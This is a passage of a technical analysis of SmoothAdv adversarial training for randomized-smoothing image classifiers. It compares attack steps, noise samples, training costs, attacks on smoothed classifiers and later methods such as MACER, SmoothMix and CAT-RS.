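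The gradient may not turn much as the image moves, because averaging over noise smooths the loss surface. For any base classifier, moving the image a distance $d$ changes the gradient of a class's vote share by at most $0.48\,d/\sigma^2$. At a vote share of one half, the gradient's length is at most $0.40/\sigma$. Even at that maximum length, where the relative change is smallest, the bound allows a relative change of up to $1.2\,d/\sigma$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 1$ this is 0.3, so the gradient can turn by at most about 18 degrees. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $0.83\sigma$, the bound no longer limits the direction. Only 3 of the 16 combinations of $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ in the grid fall below that threshold.

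The bound also describes the average over all noise, whereas an attack with one noise sample uses the network's loss on a single noisy copy. If few steps suffice because the loss on that copy is smooth, the smoothness must come from the trained network. Either training on noise or adversarial training could produce it. If training on noise were the main cause, extra steps should help more at $\sigma = 0.12$ than at $\sigma = 1.00$. Going from two PGD steps to ten raises average accuracy by 0.5 points at $\sigma = 0.12$ and 0.2 points at $\sigma = 1.00$, which gives that explanation little support.

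Another possible explanation is gradient noise. The noise vector stays fixed during an attack, so extra steps increase a fixed loss, but only the loss on one noisy copy of the input. They may tune the perturbation to that copy without making it more harmful under other noise. If so, extra steps should help more as the number of noise samples $m$ grows. With eight samples, going from two PGD steps to ten raises the average by only 0.2 points, which counts against this explanation, although eight samples may still be too few to remove the problem.

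Ten steps may also find a more harmful perturbation, but training on it may not improve the classifier. The comparison of PGD and DDN suggested that the length of the perturbation matters more than how the attack found it, and extra PGD steps leave the length almost unchanged.

An experiment on the released classifiers could distinguish between these explanations without new training. For each image, it would run PGD with 2, 10 and 100 steps on the same noise vector, then measure the loss on that vector and on, say, 1,000 fresh ones.

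- If the loss on the original vector hardly rises after two steps, the surface is easy to climb.
- If it rises there but not on the fresh vectors, the extra steps are fitting the noise.
- If it rises on both, the attack has improved and the training has failed to benefit.

Ideally one would repeat the measurement on checkpoints saved during training, since the loss surface of a finished network may be smoother than it was early on.

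### What DDN gains from its third and fourth steps

With four steps instead of two, DDN can change direction properly. It can also reach a wider range of perturbation lengths, so it crosses slightly more distant decision boundaries and fails on fewer images.

By the arithmetic of short attacks, extra steps should matter most at large budgets, where the cap on length doesn't interfere. The averages partly fit this. Going from two steps to ten lowers DDN's average by 0.2 points at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and raises it by 2.1 at 0.5, 3.2 at 1 and 1.0 at 2. The smaller gain at 2 doesn't fit, but it may be random variation. Two-step DDN's averages at budgets of 1 and 2 differ by 0.9 points, even though it perturbs images almost identically at both.

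The gain also shrinks as the noise level rises. Going from two steps to four adds about 3 points at $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, 1.6 at 0.5 and only 0.4 at 1.00. At the highest noise level, the classifier gets more than half of the test images wrong. If DDN returns misclassified images unchanged during training, extra steps have no effect on them.

The grid starts at two steps, but training CIFAR-10 classifiers with one-step PGD would show how much a single correction of direction helps. If one-step PGD did as well as two-step PGD, DDN's gain would probably come from perturbation length or fewer failures rather than from correcting the direction.

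### Two, four and eight noise samples

Salman and colleagues claim that more noise samples tend to raise certified accuracy. They base this on a plot of the best result at each radius, over both attacks and all settings. The detailed tables give the following highest values, in percent.

| Radius | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70 | 71 | 74 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 57 |
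| 0.75 | 46 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 29 | 27 | 28 |
| 1.75 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

Eight samples do 1 or 2 points better than one at the five smallest radii, but worse at radii 1.75 and 2.25, and they are never the sole best choice. The comparison somewhat favours $m=1$, which has 160 classifiers to choose from, against 61 to 64 for each of the others. It is therefore fair to say that more samples are better when going from one to two or four at small radii, but not across the whole table.

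The effect depends strongly on the budget. These are average certified accuracies for two-step PGD, over the same 20 combinations as before.

| | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0.25$ | 32.4 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 33.7 | 34.1 | 34.2 | one run failed |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 34.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 35.6 |
| $\epsilon=2$ | 32.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 | 36.3 |

At $\epsilon = 2$, accuracy rises with every doubling of $m$, by 3.6 points in total. Clean accuracy rises more. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it goes from 47% with one sample to 57% with eight, while accuracy at radius 1.75 barely changes, from 23% to 22%.

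One plausible reason is that a single perturbation must work against all $m$ noisy copies at once. With one sample, the attack can fit the perturbation to the only copy that training will use, but with eight the perturbation is a compromise, so each copy is easier to classify. Adding samples therefore resembles lowering the budget, though the effect isn't quite the same. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier trained with $\epsilon = 2$ and eight samples has the same 57% clean accuracy as one trained with $\epsilon = 1$ and one sample, but it certifies more images at radius 1.5 (28% against 23%). The extra noisy copies in each weight update may account for some of this difference.

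At the smallest budget, using more samples can lower accuracy. With ten PGD steps, $\sigma = 1.00$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, accuracy at radius 2.0 falls from 12% with one sample to 11%, 10% and then 7% as the number of samples rises to eight. Training on noise alone gives 10% at that radius. An attack this short may have little effect when it has to work on eight samples at once, but that would explain only a fall to the noise-only level, not the further drop to 7%.

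DDN does not improve steadily with more samples. With four steps, its averages are 31.1, 31.9, 31.2 and 31.3 as $m$ goes from one to eight, excluding one setting missing from the eight-sample table. With ten steps, it averages 31.7 with one sample, 32.8 with four and 30.9 with eight. Two unusually poor classifiers at $\sigma = 0.25$ cause about half of the drop between four and eight samples.

### The runs that failed

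The three classifiers that ended up at chance level all trained with PGD.

| Steps | Noise samples | $\sigma$ | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 9% |

Salman and colleagues do not explain these failures. All three runs used four or eight noise samples, as did 127 of the 348 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the tables. None of the 221 classifiers with one or two samples failed this way. If every run had the same chance of failing, all three failures would fall among the classifiers with four or eight samples about 5% of the time, so the link with the number of noise samples is only suggestive.

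Some weaker runs fit the same pattern. With four DDN steps, $\sigma = 1.00$ and $\epsilon = 2$, clean accuracy is 48% with one sample, 49% with two, 39% with four and 45% with eight. The lowest figure again comes from a run with at least four samples, but the settings don't explain why accuracy was higher with eight samples than with four.

Checking clean accuracy before certification can prevent a wasted run, because a classifier stuck at 10% accuracy is easy to spot from a few hundred noisy images.

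### What a training run costs

The training loop makes the cost easy to count. Each attack step runs the network forward and backward on $m$ noisy copies of an image, so $T$ steps take $mT$ forward and backward passes. The weight update then uses the same $m$ noise vectors around the final adversarial example, which takes another $m$. The total per training image, in each epoch, is about

$$mT + m = m(T+1).$$

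| | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=2$ | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| $T=4$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| $T=6$ | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| $T=8$ | 9 | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| $T=10$ | 11 | 22 | 44 | 88 |

Noise augmentation takes one pass by this count. The count is approximate because the attack needs gradients only with respect to the image, while the weight update needs them with respect to the weights.

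The number of passes doesn't exactly determine training time, either. A graphics card can process the $m$ noisy copies in parallel, but the attack steps must run one after another. With the same number of passes, a run with more samples and fewer steps may therefore finish sooner, as long as the card has enough memory for the larger batch.

The reported training times roughly agree with the formula. Salman and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 classifier on one NVIDIA P100 GPU in between a few hours and a few days, depending on $T$ and $m$. The formula gives a ratio of about 29 between the slowest and fastest settings, so if the fastest run took three hours, the slowest would take nearly four days. On ImageNet, training on four V100 GPUs took between two and six days, depending on whether it used SmoothAdv or noise alone. The formula gives two passes for one-step PGD and three for two-step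 DDN, which is roughly consistent with this threefold range.

By this count, the 63 classifiers with eight noise samples took nearly half of all the computation behind the published CIFAR-10 tables.

### Spending a fixed budget on steps or on noise samples

The next table compares PGD's average certified accuracy with the cost of training. For every $m$ and $T$, it leaves out the three settings in which a run failed, so that all the averages cover the same settings.

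| | Passes, $T=2$ | Accuracy, $T=2$ | Passes, $T=10$ | Accuracy, $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=1$ | 3 | 33.4 | 11 | 33.1 |
| $m=2$ | 6 | 34.2 | 22 | 34.4 |
| $m=4$ | 12 | 34.5 | 44 | 34.1 |
| $m=8$ | 24 | 33.9 | 88 | 34.1 |

About 11 or 12 passes allow either ten steps with one noise sample or two steps with four. The second option averages 1.4 points more, with a difference of nearly 3 points at $\epsilon = 2$ and none at $\epsilon = 0.25$. With 22 to 24 passes, the options are ten steps with two samples or two steps with eight, and the first is better by half a point. Neither is clearly better than two steps with two samples, which takes only 6 passes.

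For PGD on CIFAR-10, extra computation should go first to a second noise sample, and perhaps to a third and fourth if the compute budget for the attack is large. Nothing in the tables supports using more than two steps. This advice ignores the higher risk of a failed run that four or eight samples may carry, and it assumes the goal is high average accuracy. Someone who needs accuracy at one particular radius would do better to tune $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ first. At $\sigma = 0.5$ with one sample and two steps, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 2 increases accuracy at radius 1.5 from 15% to 26% with no extra passes.

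With DDN, four steps seem worth the extra computation over two. They take 5 passes instead of 3 and gain 1.4 points on average, but two-step PGD does even better with 3 passes.

### Why short attacks are risky without smoothing

SmoothAdv works with one or two steps, which is somewhat surprising because ordinary adversarial training with one step can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. The usual example is training with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) shows a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under a ten-step attack drops from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch.

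Pan retrained such a network and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the single-step training attack and the multi-step attack went from similar (cosine 0.82) to unrelated (cosine 0). The single-step attack then no longer produced useful examples, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even a three-step attack did not reveal the problem and gave a robust accuracy of up to 86%.

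*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that "abnormal" examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, appear before the collapse. Discouraging these examples during training prevented the collapse in its experiments.

According to *SORA* (2026), adding random noise to the input before the attack, as Wong and colleagues did in 2020, can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, and a 2022 method used larger noise and stopped clipping the result to the attack budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) notes that the original random start becomes less effective as the budget grows.

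The problem was not fully solved as of November 2026. Pan writes that each new fix has been followed by a new form of the failure. Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it when validation robustness drops. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none with it.

SmoothAdv resembles the noise-based fixes. It computes the gradient at a noisy image and does not count the noise towards the attack budget. Its noise is also far larger, with a standard deviation of at least 0.12 in the SmoothAdv experiments, compared with about 0.018 for Wong and colleagues' random start at the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Perhaps this noise lets SmoothAdv train safely with a single step.

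The choice of norm could explain it instead. Mehouachi and Jabari found that training collapsed when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel value, but stayed stable when it limited the $\ell_2$ length, as SmoothAdv does. However, their $\ell_2$ attack was also much smaller. Changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, whereas their $\ell_2$ budget was 32/255, or about 0.125. SmoothAdv's CIFAR-10 budgets were 2 to 16 times as large as their $\ell_2$ budget, so the stability they observed may not extend to SmoothAdv.

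The published SmoothAdv results show no sign of a collapse. If the attack had collapsed, SmoothAdv would have trained on little more than noise, and its classifiers should resemble those trained on noise alone. But on ImageNet, one-step PGD clearly beats noise alone at large radii. On CIFAR-10, two-step and ten-step PGD lower clean accuracy by similar amounts, so the short attack evidently kept working. Certification doesn't depend on an attack, so a weak one can't inflate these figures as it did in Pan's three-step test.

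The idea that noise protects SmoothAdv from catastrophic overfitting is still a hypothesis. Salman and colleagues did not test it, and they report results only for the finished classifiers, not robustness after each epoch. One could test it directly by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with one-step $\ell_2$ PGD at $\epsilon = 1$ or 2, raising $\sigma$ gradually from zero, and measuring accuracy under a long attack after every epoch. If training collapsed without noise and became stable as $\sigma$ rose, the noise would be what prevents the collapse. If training never collapsed, even without noise, the choice of norm would be the more likely explanation.

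## Attacks on trained smoothed classifiers

Attacking a trained classifier gives an upper bound on its robustness, while its certificates give a lower bound. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured the upper bound by using SmoothAdv to attack classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise alone.

### What counts as a success

A smoothed classifier draws fresh noise for every query. In the threat model of Zargarbashi and colleagues, an attacker may know the network's weights but not the noise that the classifier will draw. The perturbation therefore has to lower the correct class's share of the vote under new noise, not only on the noisy copies that the attacker tried.

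The classifier may also abstain, which empirical accuracy counts as an error. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 votes per prediction, and the classifier returned the leading class only if a binomial test with a failure rate of 0.001 confirmed its lead. If only two classes receive votes, the leader needs 67 of 100 votes, 553 of 1,000, or about 50,520 of 100,000. With 100 votes, an image whose correct class has a true share of 60% will usually count as an error, although unlimited votes would give the right answer. Empirical accuracy is a reliable upper bound only when the classifier takes enough votes to make such abstentions rare.

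*Stochastic Security* (2020) raises a related problem with evaluations of other randomised defences, which often used only 10 to 30 random draws to test whether an attack succeeded. The predicted class of many images changed from one set of draws to the next, so an attack could appear to succeed by luck. For the defence in that paper, 150 draws gave stable enough predictions.

A stricter test is to certify the adversarial point itself. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius around that point within which the smoothed classifier provably returns the wrong class. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) searches directly for points with a certified wrong class. For each wrong class, it looks for a perturbation that gets most noisy copies of the image classified as that class, then it keeps the best perturbation. It limits the perturbation's size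 with penalty terms instead of a fixed $\ell_2$ bound, so it can produce a large certificate for a wrong answer without contradicting the original image's certificate.

### From 1 to 128 noise samples

In the main experiment, Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 PGD steps and estimated each gradient from 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 noise samples. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD on the base classifier, ignoring the smoothing. At each radius, they plotted the highest accuracy among the classifiers for the four noise levels.

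With one noise sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD. It became stronger with more samples, which narrowed the gap between empirical and certified accuracy, but using more than 128 brought no noticeable improvement. The paper shows these results only as curves.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose each noisy copy's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all copies and its own random part, which is five times as long. Averaging over $m$ copies divides the length of the random part by $\sqrt{m}$, so the cosine of the angle between the average and the shared part is about $1/\sqrt{1+25/m}$.

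| Noise samples $m$ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the shared direction | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The factor of five is arbitrary, but any value gives the same shape, with large gains at first and small ones later.

Taking 20 steps does not make up for using one noise sample if the attack reuses it at every step. Microsoft's *predict.py* draws the noise once per image, before the attack begins, so every step increases the loss on the same noisy copy. Torchattacks' version draws fresh noise at every step, so 20 steps use 20 different copies. Ordinary PGD may do better than one-sample SmoothAdv because it computes its gradient at the clean image, the centre of all the noisy copies, and so cannot fit one particular noise vector.

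Averaging over random draws was already the standard way to attack randomised defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls it expectation over transformation. The number of draws an attack needs can depend on its budget. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a different randomised defence with a PGD attack that limits the change to each pixel value. Going from 10 to 20 draws per step lowered accuracy by about 1 point at a limit of 1/255 and by 6 points at 8/255. SmoothAdv might therefore level off at a different point for other budgets and datasets.

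Salman and colleagues observe that, on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of their best SmoothAdv-trained classifiers is higher than the noise-only classifiers' accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so SmoothAdv training must have made the classifiers more robust rather than merely making existing robustness easier to prove. A stronger attack would not change this conclusion, because it could only lower the noise-only classifiers' accuracy further.

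### Attackers without gradients

SmoothAdv's gradient-free estimator needs only the network's outputs, but it gave a weak attack. At roughly 9,650 samples per step, the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, a 20-step attack would take about 193,000 network runs, nearly twice as many as certifying the image.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tried three more efficient attacks that use only the predicted class. They attacked 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each, and the average perturbation was at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. An attacker with the network's gradients could probably find much shorter perturbations, so the certificates were not necessarily too small by a factor of 30.

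Experimental results seem to conflict on how many votes a defender should use. Salman and colleagues found that more votes raised accuracy under attack, because the classifier abstained less often. *Smoothed Inference for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise reports that using more votes raises accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but slows predictions. Maho and colleagues, however, found that fewer votes made their attacks less effective.

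SmoothAdv computes its perturbation from the network's gradients, so the number of votes affects only the final prediction. The attacks that Maho and colleagues used instead find the decision boundary by querying the classifier repeatedly. With few votes, the same point near the boundary can get a different answer each time, which misleads the search. The protection from using few votes depends on hiding the network from the attacker. An attacker with the weights could avoid it altogether, and one without them could repeat each query and take the majority answer, although that would take many more queries.

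### Why a weak attack can train a strong classifier

An attack that uses one noise sample works poorly against a trained smoothed classifier, but training with such attacks raised certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. During training, the attack only has to make the noisy copy that the network is about to train on harder to classify, even if the smoothed classifier's majority vote doesn't change.

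Suppose that moving an image in each of three directions changes the predicted class of a different third of its noisy copies. A one-sample attack can cause the classifier to mislabel whichever copy it uses, so it always produces a useful training example. But each perturbation changes only a third of the votes, so the correct class still wins with two thirds.

The same idea holds in general. Write $\ell(z) = -\log F_y(z)$ for the loss on a single noisy copy $z$. Then

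$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta+\eta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\ell(x+\delta+\eta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\left(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\right]\right).$$

The left-hand side is the loss that one-sample training minimises if its attack finds the worst perturbation for each noise vector. The right-hand side is the SmoothAdv loss at the worst perturbation for the smoothed classifier. The first inequality holds because choosing a separate perturbation for each noise vector cannot lower the average loss, and the second follows from Jensen's inequality. One-sample training therefore lowers an upper bound on the SmoothAdv loss. An attack of one or two steps may miss the worst perturbation, so the bound is not guaranteed in practice.

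Salman and colleagues say that extra noise samples help in training because they make the attack stronger. The attack does become stronger against the vote, but the inequality supports the earlier suggestion that it becomes weaker against each noisy copy. Extra samples may help at large budgets because they relax a training task that was harder than necessary.

Training also averages over noise in a way that a single attack cannot, because each epoch updates the weights using a new noise vector for each image, even when only one is sampled at a time.

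### The gap since 2019

Later attacks come closer to the certified radius, but a clear gap remains. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that uses the certificates. While the prediction is unchanged, the attack steps beyond the current point's certified radius, since no closer point can have a different class. Once the class changes, the attack uses the certificate for the wrong class to determine how far it can move back towards the original image while staying misclassified. Like DDN, it looks for the nearest misclassified point, but it sets its step lengths from the certificates instead of changing the perturbation's length by a fixed percentage.

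The table shows how far beyond the certified radius the successful attacks ended up, as a percentage of that radius. Success rates are in brackets.

| | Certificate-based attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 56% (91%) | 72% (92%) |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56% (96%) | 77% (99%) |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 127% (63%) | 211% (82%) |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 157% (52%) | 188% (91%) |

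An excess of 56% means an image with a certified radius of 0.5 changes class at a distance of about 0.78. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairly reliable because the success rates are similar. On ImageNet, the certificate-based attack failed on many more images, and leaving those out probably makes its perturbations look shorter.

Cullen and colleagues also tested the Carlini and Wagner attack, AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) and DeepFool, another search for the nearest misclassified point. On CIFAR-10, all three produced perturbations more than four times the certified radius. The paper lists SmoothAdv only as a training method and leaves SmoothAdv's 128-sample attack out of the comparison, so it is unclear how much using the certificates would improve a well-tuned SmoothAdv attack.

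The remaining gap could come from weak attacks or from cautious certificates. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the certificates account for part of it. The usual formula allows for a base classifier that jumps abruptly from one class to another, but a real network's probabilities change more gradually, especially after training on noise. The paper's estimate of the steepest local slope for a ResNet-110 falls from 235 without noise in training to 3.8 with $\sigma = 1.0$. Taking the slope into account gave larger radii that agreed better with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. These radii are not certificates, because the search may have missed a steeper slope.

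Sampling also widens the gap. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 samples and a smoothing noise of 0.12 in that comparison, so even a perfectly robust classifier could not have a certified radius above about 0.38. They measured empirical accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack that did not target the smoothed classifier, and they acknowledge that the measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026) gives weaker evidence. It reports robustness under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy, but it ran PGD on a different model and transferred the results. It also measured robustness only on inputs the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy covers all inputs. Its certificates used only 200 samples.

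None of these tests used DDN, although Microsoft's script can run it against a smoothed classifier. With enough steps, DDN would suit the task because it estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary. A single run therefore gives empirical accuracy at every radius, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each radius. With 100 steps and 128 noise samples, DDN would take 12,800 forward and backward passes per image, while a standard certificate takes 100,000 forward passes.

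## Later comparisons with other training methods

Between 2020 and 2022, four papers introduced new training methods and used SmoothAdv as the baseline. MACER and consistency regularisation train without an inner attack, while SmoothMix and confidence-aware training use their own attacks. Most of the four methods raise the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, but the size of the gain depends on which SmoothAdv classifier they are compared with. With a budget of 2, SmoothAdv still has the highest certified accuracy of the five methods at radii from 1.25 to 1.75. None of the four papers compares PGD with DDN while keeping all other settings equal, so the original grid remains the main evidence on that choice.

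### Average certified radius

Two classifiers are hard to rank when one is better at small radii and the other at large ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, therefore also reported a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). For $n$ test images with certified radii $R_i$ and labels $y_i$, it is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

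In the average certified radius (ACR), an image counts as zero if the smoothed classifier gets it wrong or abstains. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so an image with a radius of 0.9 adds as much as three images with a radius of 0.3.

### MACER and consistency regularisation

MACER trains the base classifier on a differentiable version of the certified radius. Let $\bar F_c$ be the average probability of class $c$ over $m$ noisy copies of an image, and let

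$$\xi = \Phi^{-1}(\bar F_y) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\max_{c \ne y} \bar F_c\right).$$

Then $\sigma\xi/2$ is the usual radius formula with averaged probabilities in place of vote shares. The loss for one image is

$$-\log \bar F_y + \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max(\gamma - \xi,\ 0),$$

where the second term applies only if the averaged probabilities favour the correct class. The first term is the SmoothAdv loss at the unperturbed image. The second pushes the radius up until it reaches $\sigma\gamma/2$. Zhai and colleagues set $\gamma = 8$, which puts the target at $4\sigma$, just above the $3.8\sigma$ that certification can return. Without a cutoff the gradient would explode, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1.

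MACER needs no attack steps, but it needs many noise samples, while SmoothAdv works well with one. At $\sigma = 0.5$, MACER's ACR was 0.306 with one sample and 0.712 with 16, the number of samples Zhai and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

Jeong and Shin proposed an even simpler method in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. It adds one term to noise augmentation:

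$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\text{CE}\left(F(x+\eta_i),\, y\right) + \lambda\, \text{CE}\left(F(x+\eta_i),\, \bar F(x)\right)\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy of a prediction against a target. The added term needs only two noise samples. Its target is the average prediction, so it falls when the predictions on the noisy copies agree and when their average is confident.

Adding the extra term to SmoothAdv also raised ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.544 to 0.555 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and from 0.785 to 0.799 at $\sigma = 1.00$, but made almost no difference at $\sigma = 0.50$.

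### SmoothMix and confidence-aware training

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) looked at how a smoothed classifier behaves further from the test images. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the correct class received 66% of the votes on average at the original images. At the points that PGD found within a distance of 5, the strongest wrong class received 82%. A confident wrong prediction has a large certified radius of its own, which limits the certified radius of the original image.

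SmoothMix reduces this confidence. Its inner attack climbs the SmoothAdv loss in $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ and has no budget, so only the total length $\alpha T$ limits the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 that total was 2, 4 or 8, depending on the noise level, while SmoothAdv's largest budget was 2. A point $\tilde x$ that far away may really look like another class, so SmoothMix does not train the network to give it the original label. Instead it draws a weight $w$ between 0 and ½ and trains on the mixture

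$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,x + w\,\tilde x, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\bar F(x) + \frac{w}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. As the image moves towards $\tilde x$, the target moves from the network's current prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The total loss adds this term to noise augmentation. An optional variant replaces the original image with the point reached after the first attack step and keeps its label, which is close to one-step SmoothAdv at no extra cost.

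*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduces CAT-RS, a method that adjusts the difficulty of training to each image.

1. Classify four noisy copies of the image and let $\hat p$ be the share that the network gets right.
2. Draw a number $K$ from a binomial distribution with four trials and success probability $\hat p$.
3. Train on the $K$ copies with the lowest losses, or on one copy if $K = 0$.
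4. If $K = 4$, also attack each copy separately, using PGD with four steps and a budget of 1, and train on the worst result.

Step 3 lets training ignore noisy copies that are too hard for the network to classify. Step 4 applies mostly to images that the network already classifies confidently. Its target is a soft label from another smoothed classifier, trained with noise alone. Computing these labels takes 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. This is done only once, and the usual training times don't include it.

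SmoothAdv looks for one perturbation that works on all the noisy copies, whereas CAT-RS finds a separate one for each. This may explain why extra copies raise certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy in CAT-RS, but raise clean accuracy in the SmoothAdv grid with $\epsilon = 2$. The number of copies in CAT-RS also changes which images get attacked, which could also contribute to the difference.

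### The SmoothAdv classifiers in each comparison

For CIFAR-10, all four papers used SmoothAdv classifiers trained with ten-step PGD, taking them from Salman and colleagues' published models where possible. The settings differ in the number of noise samples and the budget.

| Paper | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | m = 8, ε = 1 | m = 2, ε = 2 | m = 2, ε = 2 |
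| Jeong and Shin, best settings | m = 4, ε = 1 | m = 2, ε = 2 | m = 2, ε = 2 |
| Jeong, Kim and Shin | m = 4, ε = 1 | m = 8, ε = 1 | m = 2, ε = 2 |

Jeong, Park and colleagues report the same SmoothAdv accuracies as Jeong, Kim and Shin at the two lower noise levels, so they presumably used the same classifiers.

On ImageNet, the comparisons at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.00$ used one-step PGD with one noise sample. Zhai and colleagues picked the published model with the largest ACR at each noise level, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ that model was trained with two DDN steps and a budget of 1. This is the only ImageNet comparison that used DDN, and it agrees with DDN's small lead at radius 0.5 in the original ImageNet results.

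The choice of SmoothAdv classifier matters most on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, where the average certified radius (ACR) is 0.684 with $\epsilon = 1$ and 0.717 with $\epsilon = 2$. Jeong, Kim and Shin write that they chose the best settings by ACR among those in earlier work, but Jeong and Shin had published the 0.717 two years before. Jeong, Park and colleagues similarly present SmoothMix as an improvement on consistency regularisation, from 0.720 to 0.737, but Jeong and Shin had already reached 0.737 with consistency regularisation by setting $\lambda$ to 20.

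With the stronger baselines, SmoothMix's lead over SmoothAdv at this noise level shrinks from 0.053 to 0.020, and its lead over consistency regularisation disappears. CAT-RS still has a higher ACR than both, at 0.757.

### Results from 500 images

Zhai and colleagues report a larger ACR for MACER than for SmoothAdv at every noise level. Jeong and Shin then tested the published MACER classifiers on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and got lower values. They traced the difference to the original evaluation code, which by default used only 500 consecutive images.

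| ACR on CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, Zhai and colleagues | 0.538 | 0.709 | 0.787 |
| MACER, Zhai and colleagues | 0.556 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
| SmoothAdv, full test set | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| MACER, full test set | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |

On the full test set, SmoothAdv leads at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin were promoting a method that competed with both MACER and SmoothAdv, so they had no obvious reason to favor one over the other.

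Their own table also seems to mix sample sizes. All 28 nonzero accuracies in three of its rows are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 images. With 10,000 images, only about half would be. One of these rows, for noise augmentation at $\sigma = 1.00$, lists 7.6% at radius 2.25, whereas Jeong, Kim and Shin report 4.3%.

Those two values probably explain why the noise-only accuracy at radius 2.25 in the SmoothAdv paper fell from 8% in June 2019 to 4% in the final version, a change the paper does not explain. If so, the June figures came from 500 images, as did the detailed CIFAR-10 tables, which kept the older numbers. Each accuracy in those tables would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points instead of half a point. Comparisons between classifiers are less affected because all of them were tested on the same images. Still, some of the variation between nearly identical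 training runs may come from the small test set rather than from training.

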